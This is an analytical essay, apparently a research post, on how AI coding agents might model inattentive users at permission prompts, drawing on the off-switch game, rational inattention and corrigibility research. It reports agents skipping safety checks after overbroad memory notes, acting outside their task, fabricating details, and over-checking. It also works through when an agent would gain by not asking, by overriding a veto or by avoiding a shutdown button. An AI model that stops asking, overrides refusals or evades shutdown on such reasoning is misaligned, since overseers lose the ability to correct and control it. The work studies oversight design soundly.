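In the Boltzmann model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the overseer approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and so stops a harmful action at least half the time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model will therefore draw the wrong conclusions from an inattentive user's clicks.

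### Where the model comes from

The formula started as a theory of how people choose among a few separate options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues explain in *LESS is More* (2020), the Boltzmann model makes the weight the exponential of the option's value. At a permission prompt, approving has weight exp(U/β) and stopping, which is worth 0, has weight 1, so approval's share of the total is the formula above.

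Economists also derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person always picks the option that seems best but misjudges each option's value by a random amount. For the derivation to work, the errors have to follow an extreme value distribution, and Matějka and McKay point out that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why they should.

Roboticists adopted the model for inverse reinforcement learning, or working out what a person wants from what they do. If a robot assumes that people never make mistakes, a single slip can rule out the person's actual goal. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action with some probability, so a slip is only weak evidence against that goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that a popular method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, is equivalent to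 treating people as Boltzmann-rational. The model also needs little data. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, say it predicts accurately in new settings when people are close to optimal.

Noise can make people easier to learn from. A rational overseer's answers show only whether U is positive, while a Boltzmann overseer's approval rate also shows how large U is compared with β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some problems a Boltzmann person's behaviour reveals their preferences completely, while a rational person's reveals nothing.

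*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications, including one in which people spend energy on finding out which choice is best. It still concludes that random noise can't account for all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice. (Most of this literature uses β for the reverse quantity, so that a high β means a more rational person. Here β remains the amount of noise.)

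### What it predicts at a permission prompt

The predictions are easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive values mean that approval is more likely. For a Boltzmann overseer,

log-odds of approval = U/β

Because β is positive, the log-odds of approval have the same sign as U. The overseer therefore approves a harmful action less than half the time at any level of noise. Differences between people can't change this, since the average of probabilities below one half is also below one half.

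In the Boltzmann model, errors become rarer as the stakes grow, and gains and losses of the same size have the same error rate. An overseer who approves 97% of actions worth +1 (log-odds of 3.48) must also refuse 97% of actions worth −1, and would approve an action worth −5 about once in 35 million requests.

In the Boltzmann model, the number of earlier prompts doesn't affect how a user responds to the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan show that, given the current situation, the modeled person's next action doesn't depend on their past actions. In their example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. A forecaster who uses the model and knows what the commuter values still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day.

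### How the predictions fare

The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. The log-odds are ln(910/143) = +1.85, so U = 1.85β. An agent that fits the model to these answers would infer that the testers wanted the dangerous commands, and a different β would only change how much it thought they wanted them. If the testers were Boltzmann-rational and disliked harm, at least 73% of the commands must have been harmless, although they were meant to be clearly dangerous.

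One reply is that approving may have been worth something to the testers, since they had no files to lose and wanted to get on with their task. The model then fits, but only because U is the value of the click to the tester, whereas the off-switch game defines U as the value of the action to the user.

The set of buttons offered could also push approvals above one half. Bobu and colleagues had people choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same path on the left but three similar ones on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, because it counts each path as a separate option.

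A prompt that offers "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" and "no" has the same structure, because two of its three options approve the action. In the Boltzmann model, having n equally good ways to approve instead of one adds ln(n) to the log-odds of approval. A harmful action would need at least seven approving buttons to reach an approval rate of 86.4%.

The model also has trouble with the decline over a session. As the testers' approval of dangerous commands rose from about 83% to about 95%, the log-odds of approval rose from 1.59 to 2.94. If β stayed the same, the dangerous commands became almost twice as attractive during the session. If the value of the commands stayed the same, β fell by nearly half, which would mean the testers became more rational as they tired.

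*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, so β could rise with the number of prompts, which would allow for fatigue. But extra noise can raise the approval rate for a harmful action to at most 50%, and the testers' approval rate started well above that.

The gap between plans and commands is weaker evidence against the model, because plans vary in quality. Claude Code's users approve 61% of plans and 97% of commands, which gives log-odds of 0.45 and 3.48. If all plans were alike and all commands were alike, one command would be worth nearly eight times as much as a plan for the whole task, which is absurd. However, U is the value of approving a plan compared with refusing it, and refusing it usually leads to a better plan. A Boltzmann overseer with very little noise would therefore reject 39% of plans if 39% of them were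 worth sending back.

The model also fits people better when their only job is to judge requests. Yan's participants approved 40% of overreaching actions when they judged every action themselves, which is consistent with the model's prediction that users approve actions they should reject less than half the time.

### A habit of approving

Inattentive users already expect to say yes before they look at a prompt, and the Boltzmann model leaves this out. Rational inattention includes it. With p still the share of prompts that the user approves and λ the price of information, the theory's formula in the form that Wang (2026) uses in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* is

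log-odds of approval = ln(p/(1 − p)) + U/λ

The term with p represents the user's habit, and U/λ represents the effect of the prompt's contents. With p = 1/2, the habit term is 0 and the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann model. Matějka and McKay show that this happens when the options look alike before the person investigates them, but approving and refusing don't look alike to someone who has just approved a hundred harmless commands.

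Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so their habit term is ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. The log-odds of approval for the dangerous commands were 1.85, so the content term is 1.85 − 3.48 = −1.63. Unlike the Boltzmann estimate, this has the right sign. The danger greatly reduced the odds of approval, from about 32 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but approval was still much more likely than rejection.

Both approval rates can come from a single optimal policy. Suppose, as before, that 1 action in 1,000 loses 500 and the others gain 1. When λ is about 358, a user following the best policy approves 97% of all requests and 89% of the harmful ones, close to the testers' 86.4%. The match is partly luck because the stakes are invented, but the example shows that someone can approve most dangerous commands without wanting them and without answering at random.

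*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) finds the same tendency towards habitual behaviour in a broader model, where people may also have trouble telling the options apart.

Economists can estimate λ, which measures how much effort it takes to get information, from real choices. Wang does this for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. The estimated λ was close to zero when a task's description specified both what the worker had to do and how much work it involved. Workers habitually declined tasks. In the model, the average chance that a worker takes a task is 2.62%, and it would be 12.87% if the worker had full information.

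Wang's method needs data in which one factor changes the payoff and another changes only how hard it is to learn the payoff. Neither factor varies in Anthropic's published figures, so they can't show whether the −1.63 arose because information was hard to get or because the commands seemed only mildly harmful to the testers.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours in X-rays, separates similar influences in another way. In this theory, each request gives the user an impression of danger, and the user refuses when that impression passes a threshold. Harmful requests give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so some harmless requests seem more dangerous than some harmful ones.

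Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from harmful and safe requests, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the user can't tell them apart. Bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means a leaning towards approval. The two rates determine both:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-veto rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-veto rate)]

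Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. The testers' catch rate and the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse give d′ = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78. The next table compares this with the experiments in which people only judged requests. The last column gives the number the Boltzmann model would use, and a positive number there implies that people wanted the harmful actions.

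| Study and condition | Catch rate | False-veto rate | d′ | c | Log-odds of approving harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with users' 3% | 13.6% | 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | +1.85 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 8% | 1.28 | 0.77 | +0.20 |
| Yan, user judges every action | 60% | 6% | 1.80 | 0.65 | −0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.79 | 0.19 | −1.15 |

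The testers were the worst at telling harmful requests from safe ones and leaned furthest towards approval. With answers from only 20 people, the +0.20 in the second row is too close to zero to count against the Boltzmann model.

A strong bias isn't necessarily a mistake. If harm occurs once in 1,000 requests and causes a loss of 500, a user with a sensitivity of 0.78 does best by refusing about 10% of safe requests and catching 31% of harmful ones. The threshold in the first row would be right if the loss were about 310.

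The 0.78 figure is an average over testers and may not describe any of them. The 143 catches could have come from a careful 14% of testers who read every prompt, or from testers who each read roughly one prompt in seven. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results fit both explanations.

Neither theory explains the falling catch rate unless something changes during the session. Together, they suggest comparing the testers' early and late answers to ordinary prompts to find out what changed. If the testers stopped taking in the content, they would have kept refusing about 3% of safe commands, and d′ would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.24. If they could still tell the commands apart but leaned further towards approval, they would have refused less than 1% of safe commands.

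Wängberg and colleagues' model avoids the misfit by using separate error rates, but it can fit any pair of rates equally well, so it can't predict how the rates will change with the stakes or the length of a session.

### What a click reveals

All these fits combine the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's real users with the 86.4% rate of the paid testers, who may have approved ordinary prompts at a different rate than real users do.

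The same uncertainty affects what an agent can learn from an answer. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that an action is harmful. An approval multiplies the odds of harm by the approval rate for harmful actions divided by the rate for safe ones, which is 0.864/0.97 = 0.89. A veto multiplies them by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for other rates at which the testers might have approved safe commands.

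| Approval of safe commands | Effect of content on log-odds | d′ | Chance of harm after an approval | Chance of harm after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 740 |
| 97% | −1.63 | 0.78 | 1 in 1,120 | 1 in 220 |
| 99% | −2.74 | 1.23 | 1 in 1,140 | 1 in 75 |

An approval barely changes the estimated chance of harm, whichever row is right. A veto changes it more, but how much more depends heavily on the missing number.

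An agent that counts each approval as fresh evidence will still become overconfident. A hundred approvals of similar commands would multiply the odds of harm by 0.89 a hundred times, lowering the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 million. But if the user wasn't reading the commands, the hundredth approval adds no evidence beyond the first.

Drawing on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn against this mistake. They argue that clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future, because repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. One interviewee often approves without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". The warning matters most for permission systems that learn from past decisions.

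Vetoes can also be hard to interpret. Another interviewee asks why the agent wants to delete a file and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete it personally, so a refusal from this person doesn't mean the deletion is harmful. The same interviewee refused several requests during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. It was unclear whether this new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

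### Rational about the wrong command

A defender of the Boltzmann model could say that it describes users correctly but that U is the wrong input, because people respond to what they believe a command does. If the testers mistook the dangerous commands for routine ones, they had good reason to approve them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person this way, as Boltzmann-rational with respect to an estimate of value that approaches the truth over time.

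The defence works well when a prompt hides important information. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, for example, approved far fewer harmful requests when the prompt stated the consequence. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected. These people may have judged sensibly given the information they had.

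The Boltzmann model works less well for Anthropic's testers, who had the dangerous text in front of them. Suppose they all shared one belief about it and β was the same for both kinds of prompt. Log-odds of approval of 1.85 for the dangerous command and 3.48 for a routine one then imply that they valued the dangerous command at 53% of the routine one. If a safe action gains 1, a harmful one loses 500, and the testers put the chance of harm from a routine command at 1 in 1,000, they would have put it at only about 1 in 680 for the dangerous command. Anyone who had read and understood a clearly dangerous command would have raised their estimate far more. Most testers probably didn't read it or didn't understand it, and this missing information explains their approvals more than random noise does.

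Anyone defending the model this way also has to explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they gained experience, when their estimates should have been improving. One plausible explanation is that they learned, correctly, that nearly all prompts are safe. But then their answer to one prompt would depend on the prompts before it, much as it does through the habit term in rational inattention.

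Mistaken beliefs also can't easily explain why a change of colour or layout made Vance and colleagues' students more careful, or why some of Yan's participants approved plainly described actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take.

Researchers could test the defence by asking people, right after they click, what the command would do. Someone with a mistaken belief about the command could describe that belief, while someone who hadn't looked could only guess.

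### Learning from people with the wrong model

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent that assumes the wrong kind of human error can infer preferences very badly. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and inferred their preferences as if they were Boltzmann-rational. The inferred preferences could be less accurate than the initial guess made before observing any behaviour. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

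An agent that assumes a 90% habit of approving when the true figure is 97% underestimates the effect of the commands' content, at −0.35 instead of −1.63, but still concludes that the user disliked the dangerous commands. An agent that assumes no habit concludes that the user liked them.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this with a general result. For ranking different ways of behaving, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of β but to no other kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that it is robust to a wrong β. A wrong β rescales every estimate of U without changing its sign, whereas leaving out a habit term of 3.48 turns −1.63 into +1.85.

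Inattention can also distort estimates of how good or bad an option is. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) considers a person who finds one of two options easier to investigate. An economist who fits the plain formula to this person's choices will overestimate that option's value at its best and underestimate it at its worst.

Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong model matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues prove that such cases exist but consider them contrived, because their example changes a person's behaviour at exactly the points the robot observes.

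They also prove a more hopeful result, that under certain conditions the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most 2/c times the average gap between the assumed and actual behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an observed action responds to the preferences, and is unrelated to bias.

For an overseer who follows a Boltzmann curve, with or without a habit term, this constant depends on π(1 − π), where π is the probability of approval. That product falls from 0.25 when π is 0.5 to 0.029 when π is 0.97, which makes the guarantee almost nine times weaker. The guarantee disappears for a user who approves everything, so the hopeful result offers little reassurance about rubber-stamping.

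Laidlaw and Dragan change the Boltzmann model so that a person settles on a whole policy, meaning a way of acting in every situation, and better policies are more likely. After watching a commuter take route A for four days, a forecaster using this model expects route A again. In the cooking game Overcooked, their model predicted real players far better than the original Boltzmann model did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

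This approach could represent a user who never reads prompts, because each unexamined approval would make the next one more likely. It assumes that people's choices are usually close to optimal, and approving everything is fairly close to optimal when harm is rare.

More recent work lets the assumed noise vary from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Another language model estimates the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias. The choice then receives the weight

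1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A trustworthy choice can have a weight close to 1, and a suspect one a weight close to 0. The judge considers the answer as well as the question, so a person who avoids a tempting mistake keeps a high weight.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke known biases, with simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased response three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted weights were significantly less likely to prefer biased responses.

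An agent could treat permission prompts in a similar way, giving little weight to an approval that arrived within a second or came after a hundred others. With a weight of 0, the formula makes approval and refusal equally likely whatever the action is worth. A user who always approves doesn't behave this way, but the inference is still right because the approval counts as no evidence of the action's worth. The agent still wouldn't know what the user would have answered after reading the prompt.

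## Does an inattentive user give the agent reason not to ask?

An agent whose user rarely reads prompts has much less to gain from asking, but it usually has little to gain from not asking either. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and loses 500, while each of the others gains 1. If the agent couldn't ask, it would act, because the average action is worth 0.499. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.5 × catch rate per prompt and gives up an average gain of 0.999 × false-veto rate. The catch rates in the next table come from Anthropic's testers. For the testers' false-veto rate, the table uses 3%, the share of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse.

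| Overseer | Catch rate | Loss prevented per 1,000 prompts | Gain given up per 1,000 prompts | Δ per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 85 | 30 | 0.055 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 68 | 30 | 0.038 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 25 | 30 | −0.005 |

The average tester provides about 8% of the benefit that a rational overseer would. Asking has no net benefit (Δ = 0) at a catch rate of about 6%, and the testers were just below that late in a session. Even then, asking them loses only 5 per 1,000 prompts, whereas asking a rational overseer would save 500.

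Small changes in the assumptions could make Δ in the last row positive. The stakes are invented, and the two rates come from different groups: the miss rate for dangerous commands comes from paid testers, and the 3% refusal rate comes from real users. If tired testers refused only 2% of safe commands, Δ would be +0.005. If they could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones and had only become readier to approve, they would have refused about 0.5% of safe commands, and Δ would be about +0.02. A refusal may also lose less than the whole gain, since the agent can often reach the same result another way.

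The finding that most of the benefit is lost is more robust. Even if the late testers never refused a safe command, Δ would be only 0.025, or 5% of its value with a rational overseer.

### When the prompt itself has a cost

The calculation so far leaves out the time and distraction that each prompt causes the user. If these amount to k, asking is worthwhile only when Δ is greater than k. Suppose a routine action saves the user one minute. A prompt is then worth 30 seconds with a rational overseer, 3.3 seconds with an early tester and 2.3 seconds with an average one.

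People can dismiss a familiar warning in about that time. Chrome users typically took 1.7 seconds to click through the most common certificate warning. At that speed, asking an average tester has a net benefit of about 0.6 seconds per prompt, and asking a late tester has a net loss of about 2 seconds. These figures leave out the agent's waiting time and the time it takes the user to get back to interrupted work, which could easily make the first figure negative too. If the agent sits idle for five minutes while the user is in a meeting, and the user needed the result, the delay outweighs the benefit of asking even a user who reads every prompt perfectly.

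Higher stakes don't rescue a prompt that the user barely reads. For given error rates, Δ can never exceed

P(fine) × mean gain × (catch rate − false-veto rate)

and it reaches this limit when the action is worth exactly zero on average, so that the agent has no leaning of its own. For a late tester the two rates are only two percentage points apart, so the limit is about 0.02, or 1.2 seconds. If a prompt takes longer than that, no size of loss makes it worth showing to this user. For an average tester the limit is about 6 seconds.

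This assumes that the catch rate doesn't change as the stakes rise. Many developers say they read requests to delete files more carefully than other requests. If they do, prompts for those requests are worth more than the limit suggests, and prompts for routine commands are worth less.

### Acting, asking and stopping

An inattentive user can also lead the agent to stop rather than act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with a negative Δ stops if it expects the action to do harm on average. In the next table, 1 action in 1,000 is still harmful, but the size of the loss varies. The table again assigns no penalty to prompts. The fourth row uses the 60% catch rate and 6% false-veto rate of the participants in Yan's experiment who judged every action.

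| Overseer | Act unasked if the loss is below | Ask if the loss is between | Stop if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 600 | 600 and 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Average tester | 220 | 220 and 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Tester early in a session | 180 | 180 and 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Yan's participants | 100 | 100 and 2,350 | 2,350 |
| Rational | never | any loss | never |

Inattention narrows, at both ends, the range of losses for which asking is the agent's best choice. When a harmful action would cause only a small loss, the agent does better to act without asking, because the few harms the user stops don't make up for the good actions the user refuses. When the loss would be large, the agent does better not to propose the action at all, because an inattentive user approves too many harmful ones.

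The upper end matters more for safety. If the harmful action loses 2,000, acting unasked is worth −1.00 on average and asking the average tester is worth −0.76. Asking is better than acting unasked, but doing nothing is worth 0, which is better than both. If the agent proposes the action anyway and proceeds when the user clicks "yes", the approval doesn't protect anyone.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) raises the same concern about controls for banks. It argues that if a person approves actions only as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration or the firm's policy states. A firm that relies on human approval as a safeguard may then allow actions it would never have let the agent take alone.

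In the off-switch game, the agent's only alternative to acting or asking is to switch itself off, but a coding agent can often find a safer way to do the job. In the example of the old branches, deletion is worth 10 if the user wanted it and −50 if it destroys a colleague's work. If the agent copies the branches before deleting them, the gain falls to 9, and the loss falls to 2 because the work can be restored. The inattentive user in the table has the average tester's catch rate and a 3% false-veto rate.

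| Chance that deletion is harmful | Delete unasked | Ask an attentive user | Ask an inattentive user | Copy, then delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 30% | −8 | 7 | −6.2 | 5.7 |

The agent should ask in both cases if the user is attentive, and make the copy in both if the user is inattentive, even in the first case, where asking is still slightly better than deleting the branches outright. Making a mistake reversible helps the agent more when it can rely less on its user to catch the mistake.

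### Ignored prompts and the stop button

A user who ignores prompts may still be good at stopping the agent. The agent chooses when to prompt, and usually nothing is wrong at that point, but a user normally presses a stop button after noticing something. A 5% catch rate at prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person interrupts. In Claude Code, experienced users approve more automatically and also interrupt more often.

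Every prompt also takes some of the user's time, even when the action is harmless, while a stop button takes none until somebody presses it. A stop button can also limit harm that the user failed to prevent. Suppose an agent has misunderstood which files are old and deletes one every second. A user who approved the clean-up without reading the prompt, but looks up a minute later, can still press stop and save all but the first 60 files.

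*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats any choice not to defer to the human as disabling the off switch. It proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. This interpretation makes sense only in a game with one decision. In a coding session, the agent can skip one approval prompt and still obey the next instruction to stop.

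*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an agent that skips some questions but still shuts off when told to. The essay leaves open whether this agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

The essay's analysis of repeated play also helps explain why a tool should have both a "no" option and a stop button. Suppose a game has 100 rounds and the human can reject a proposal only by ordering the agent to shut off. The agent then has a reason to ignore the order, since it might have a better proposal for the next round. The essay removes this reason by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. At a permission prompt, "no" works like "wait", while the stop button is the order to shut off. If a user says "no" carelessly, that gives the agent no grounds to discount the stop button.

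In the model, an agent prefers to act without asking exactly when it would also want to overrule the user's veto. With the late testers' rates, a vetoed action is worth +0.17 on average, so an agent free to ignore a refusal would gain slightly by doing so. With the average tester's rates, a vetoed action is worth about −1.3, so the agent should obey. A small change in the agent's estimate of its user can therefore move it from not asking to ignoring a refusal.

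### Should an agent judge its overseer?

One could object that an agent shouldn't estimate its overseer's competence at all, because the estimate may be wrong or biased in the agent's favor.

A small error in the estimated false-veto rate can change the sign of Δ. For a late tester, the sign flips if the rate is 2% instead of 3%, and no agent could learn a user's false-veto rate that precisely from a day of clicks. The agent can also undervalue a good overseer by underestimating how often its own actions cause harm. If harm occurs in 1 action in 1,000, asking someone as careful as Yan's participants is worth 0.24 per prompt. An agent that believes harm is ten times rarer would calculate −0.03 and stop asking.

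Milli and colleagues study a related mistake in simulations where a robot works out what a person wants from their orders and may disobey. When the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and the person can end up worse off than with a robot that follows every order. They call this "rebellion regret". When the model includes extra considerations that don't matter, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the true model, and still does better than one that follows every order. An agent that doesn't know the user's colleagues use the old branches makes the first kind of mistake, so it would take the user's refusal to delete them for a slip.

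Carey shows how much harm such errors can do when the agent decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order. In Carey's example, the agent's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, and half the time this error makes a very harmful action look attractive. In those 5% of games the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in a game is 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can average 0.9.

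Hard-coding has limits too. If the agent can take a route on which the button never becomes available, the faulty version takes it and the average is negative again. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received works only if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that programmers can verify, and not on the accuracy of the agent's whole model of the world. A stop button that the surrounding software handles without input from the language model comes close to this.

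The worry about convenience is harder to quantify. An agent whose user approves 97 of 100 prompts could infer that the user trusts it and would not mind being asked less. It could also infer that the user isn't reading the prompts, so asking is pointless. Both inferences lead to fewer questions, and training that rewards finished tasks could favour either one, regardless of which is true. The warning from Salerno and colleagues about repeated approvals applies to the first inference, and the second needs the same caution.

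Still, an agent can't avoid making some estimate of its overseer. Assuming that every user is rational is also an estimate, and it is wrong for most users. In the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one commenter argues that human error does little damage if the agent knows exactly how the human errs, and that the real danger is a wrong model of the human. The person replying agrees that this problem is severe and prefers agents designed to cope with it, perhaps by staying uncertain about which model is right.

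Uncertainty about whether the user is attentive favours asking, but this depends heavily on there being a real chance of a careful answer. Suppose the agent thinks its user is either a late tester or a perfect reader. Skipping a prompt gains 0.005 in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so the agent should skip it only if it is more than 99% sure that the user is a late tester. If each prompt also takes two seconds, the threshold falls to about 92%. If the other possibility is an average tester instead of a perfect reader, the threshold with the two-second delay is about 11%.

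A more cautious policy lets doubts about the user make the agent more careful but never less. When the agent suspects that nobody is reading, it may stop, make a copy or choose a smaller step, but it may not skip a question it would otherwise have asked. In the example where harm loses 2,000, the agent gains 0.76 per action by stopping instead of asking an average tester, so the policy keeps the most valuable use of the estimate. The policy gives up little by comparison. With a late tester who clicks in 1.7 seconds, 1,000 unnecessary prompts waste about 28 minutes. That is still a burden, and it could make the user less attentive.

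Milli and colleagues suggest testing the robot's model before relying on it. The robot obeys for an initial period, in this case ten orders, and then checks how often it would have chosen what the person ordered. If the two don't match almost every time, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this works better than trusting a model that leaves out relevant considerations.

The check probably wouldn't work at permission prompts. An agent mostly proposes actions that it considers good, so a user who approves 97% of them agrees with it 97% of the time, even if its model is badly wrong. In a similar failure described by Carey, an agent that can't tell two actions apart sees the human repeatedly choose the better one, concludes that it predicted every choice correctly, and then always takes the worse one.

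Nayebi's agent avoids the whole question by treating deference as a fixed rule, whatever it thinks of the user.

A fixed rule also has a drawback, since it gives up the advantage that Milli and colleagues proved for a robot with a correct model of an imperfect person. That advantage eventually becomes larger when the person makes worse decisions, but the robot also learns more slowly because the person's orders are noisier evidence of what they want. Milli and colleagues advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now making sure that any errors are on the side of obedience. For coding agents, a vendor or an employer could instead test many users to estimate how reliable their decisions are, and then choose in the settings which actions need a prompt. The agent would then never have to conclude from one person's clicks that it may stop asking them.

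### What language-model agents do

All these results describe an ideal reasoner. No published experiment appears to test whether language-model agents ask less when their user seems careless. Such an experiment would give an agent the same task and instructions each time, vary only whether the user seems to be reading, and count how often the agent asked or chose a safer action.

The closest evidence concerns users who tell an agent to stop asking. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents carry out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it the note at the start of an unrelated, simulated task with much higher stakes,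 where it would find a reason to check before going ahead if it looked around. In one scenario, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of these tasks. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. These tasks all involved code, but the effect was about as large in everyday tasks. Part of the problem was how the agents wrote the notes. A model rated 599 of them and judged 93% broader than what the user had said. Agents that received the original conversation instead of a note still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of tasks.

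These agents had no reason to think their user was careless, since someone who doesn't want questions about a to-do file may still read a payment request closely. They seem to have stretched a permission too far rather than calculated that the user's answer was worthless. Such a calculation wouldn't explain why the notes also led agents to skip safety checks they could have run themselves without disturbing anyone. An ideal reasoner with an inattentive user would value those checks more, because nobody else is likely to catch the mistake.

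Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour and mostly tested one family of models, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in real use. The direction of the result is still worrying, because users tired of prompts are the most likely to tell an agent to stop asking.

An agent's software may matter more than anything it infers about the user. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often they did something outside the task, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, went outside the task in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the language model inside it. The three more permissive agents, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6 as the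 language model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not account for the whole gap.

The agents also depended heavily on being told their limits. When the instructions no longer stated what the user had consented to, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. None of these comparisons varied how attentive the user seemed.

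Some language models can judge whether a check is worthwhile when they are given the numbers. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they worked with an unreliable partner and made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The instructions stated how the partner behaved and the penalty for each option. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios.

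Most of the other models checked too much. In 32 scenarios where the first check wasn't worth its price, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times. The models bought 108 unnecessary checks in total, 61 of which would have been useless even if they were free. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Comparing that reduction with the check's price is the same as comparing Δ with the cost of a prompt, and these models erred towards asking. However, the experiment stated the catch rate, so it can't show how an agent would estimate a real user's.

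An impatient user can also lead an agent to stop asking for information it needs. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that help people find social services, includes a user who asks for housing help in Brazil, Indiana, and tells the agent to hurry up. The agent, running the older model GPT-4.1-mini, made up a county and an appointment time and recommended the wrong service. Leaving the missing details blank would have been safer. This is a single illustrative case, and being in a hurry isn't the same as being careless.

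## Can fewer prompts make oversight better?

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and nothing the agent does can change how well the overseer decides. In a real session the agent asks repeatedly, and each prompt leaves the overseer less attention for later ones, so the agent's own questions help determine the catch rate.

Each prompt then makes the user slightly worse at answering the rest. Anthropic measured a fall in the catch rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the fall is steady, each prompt lowers the catch rate on all later ones by 0.24 percentage points. If 1 action in 1,000 loses 500, the expected harm per action is 0.5. The first prompt in a session of 51 then reduces the value of each of the next 50 by 0.0012, or 0.06 in total, which is more than its own Δ of 0.055 with an early tester.

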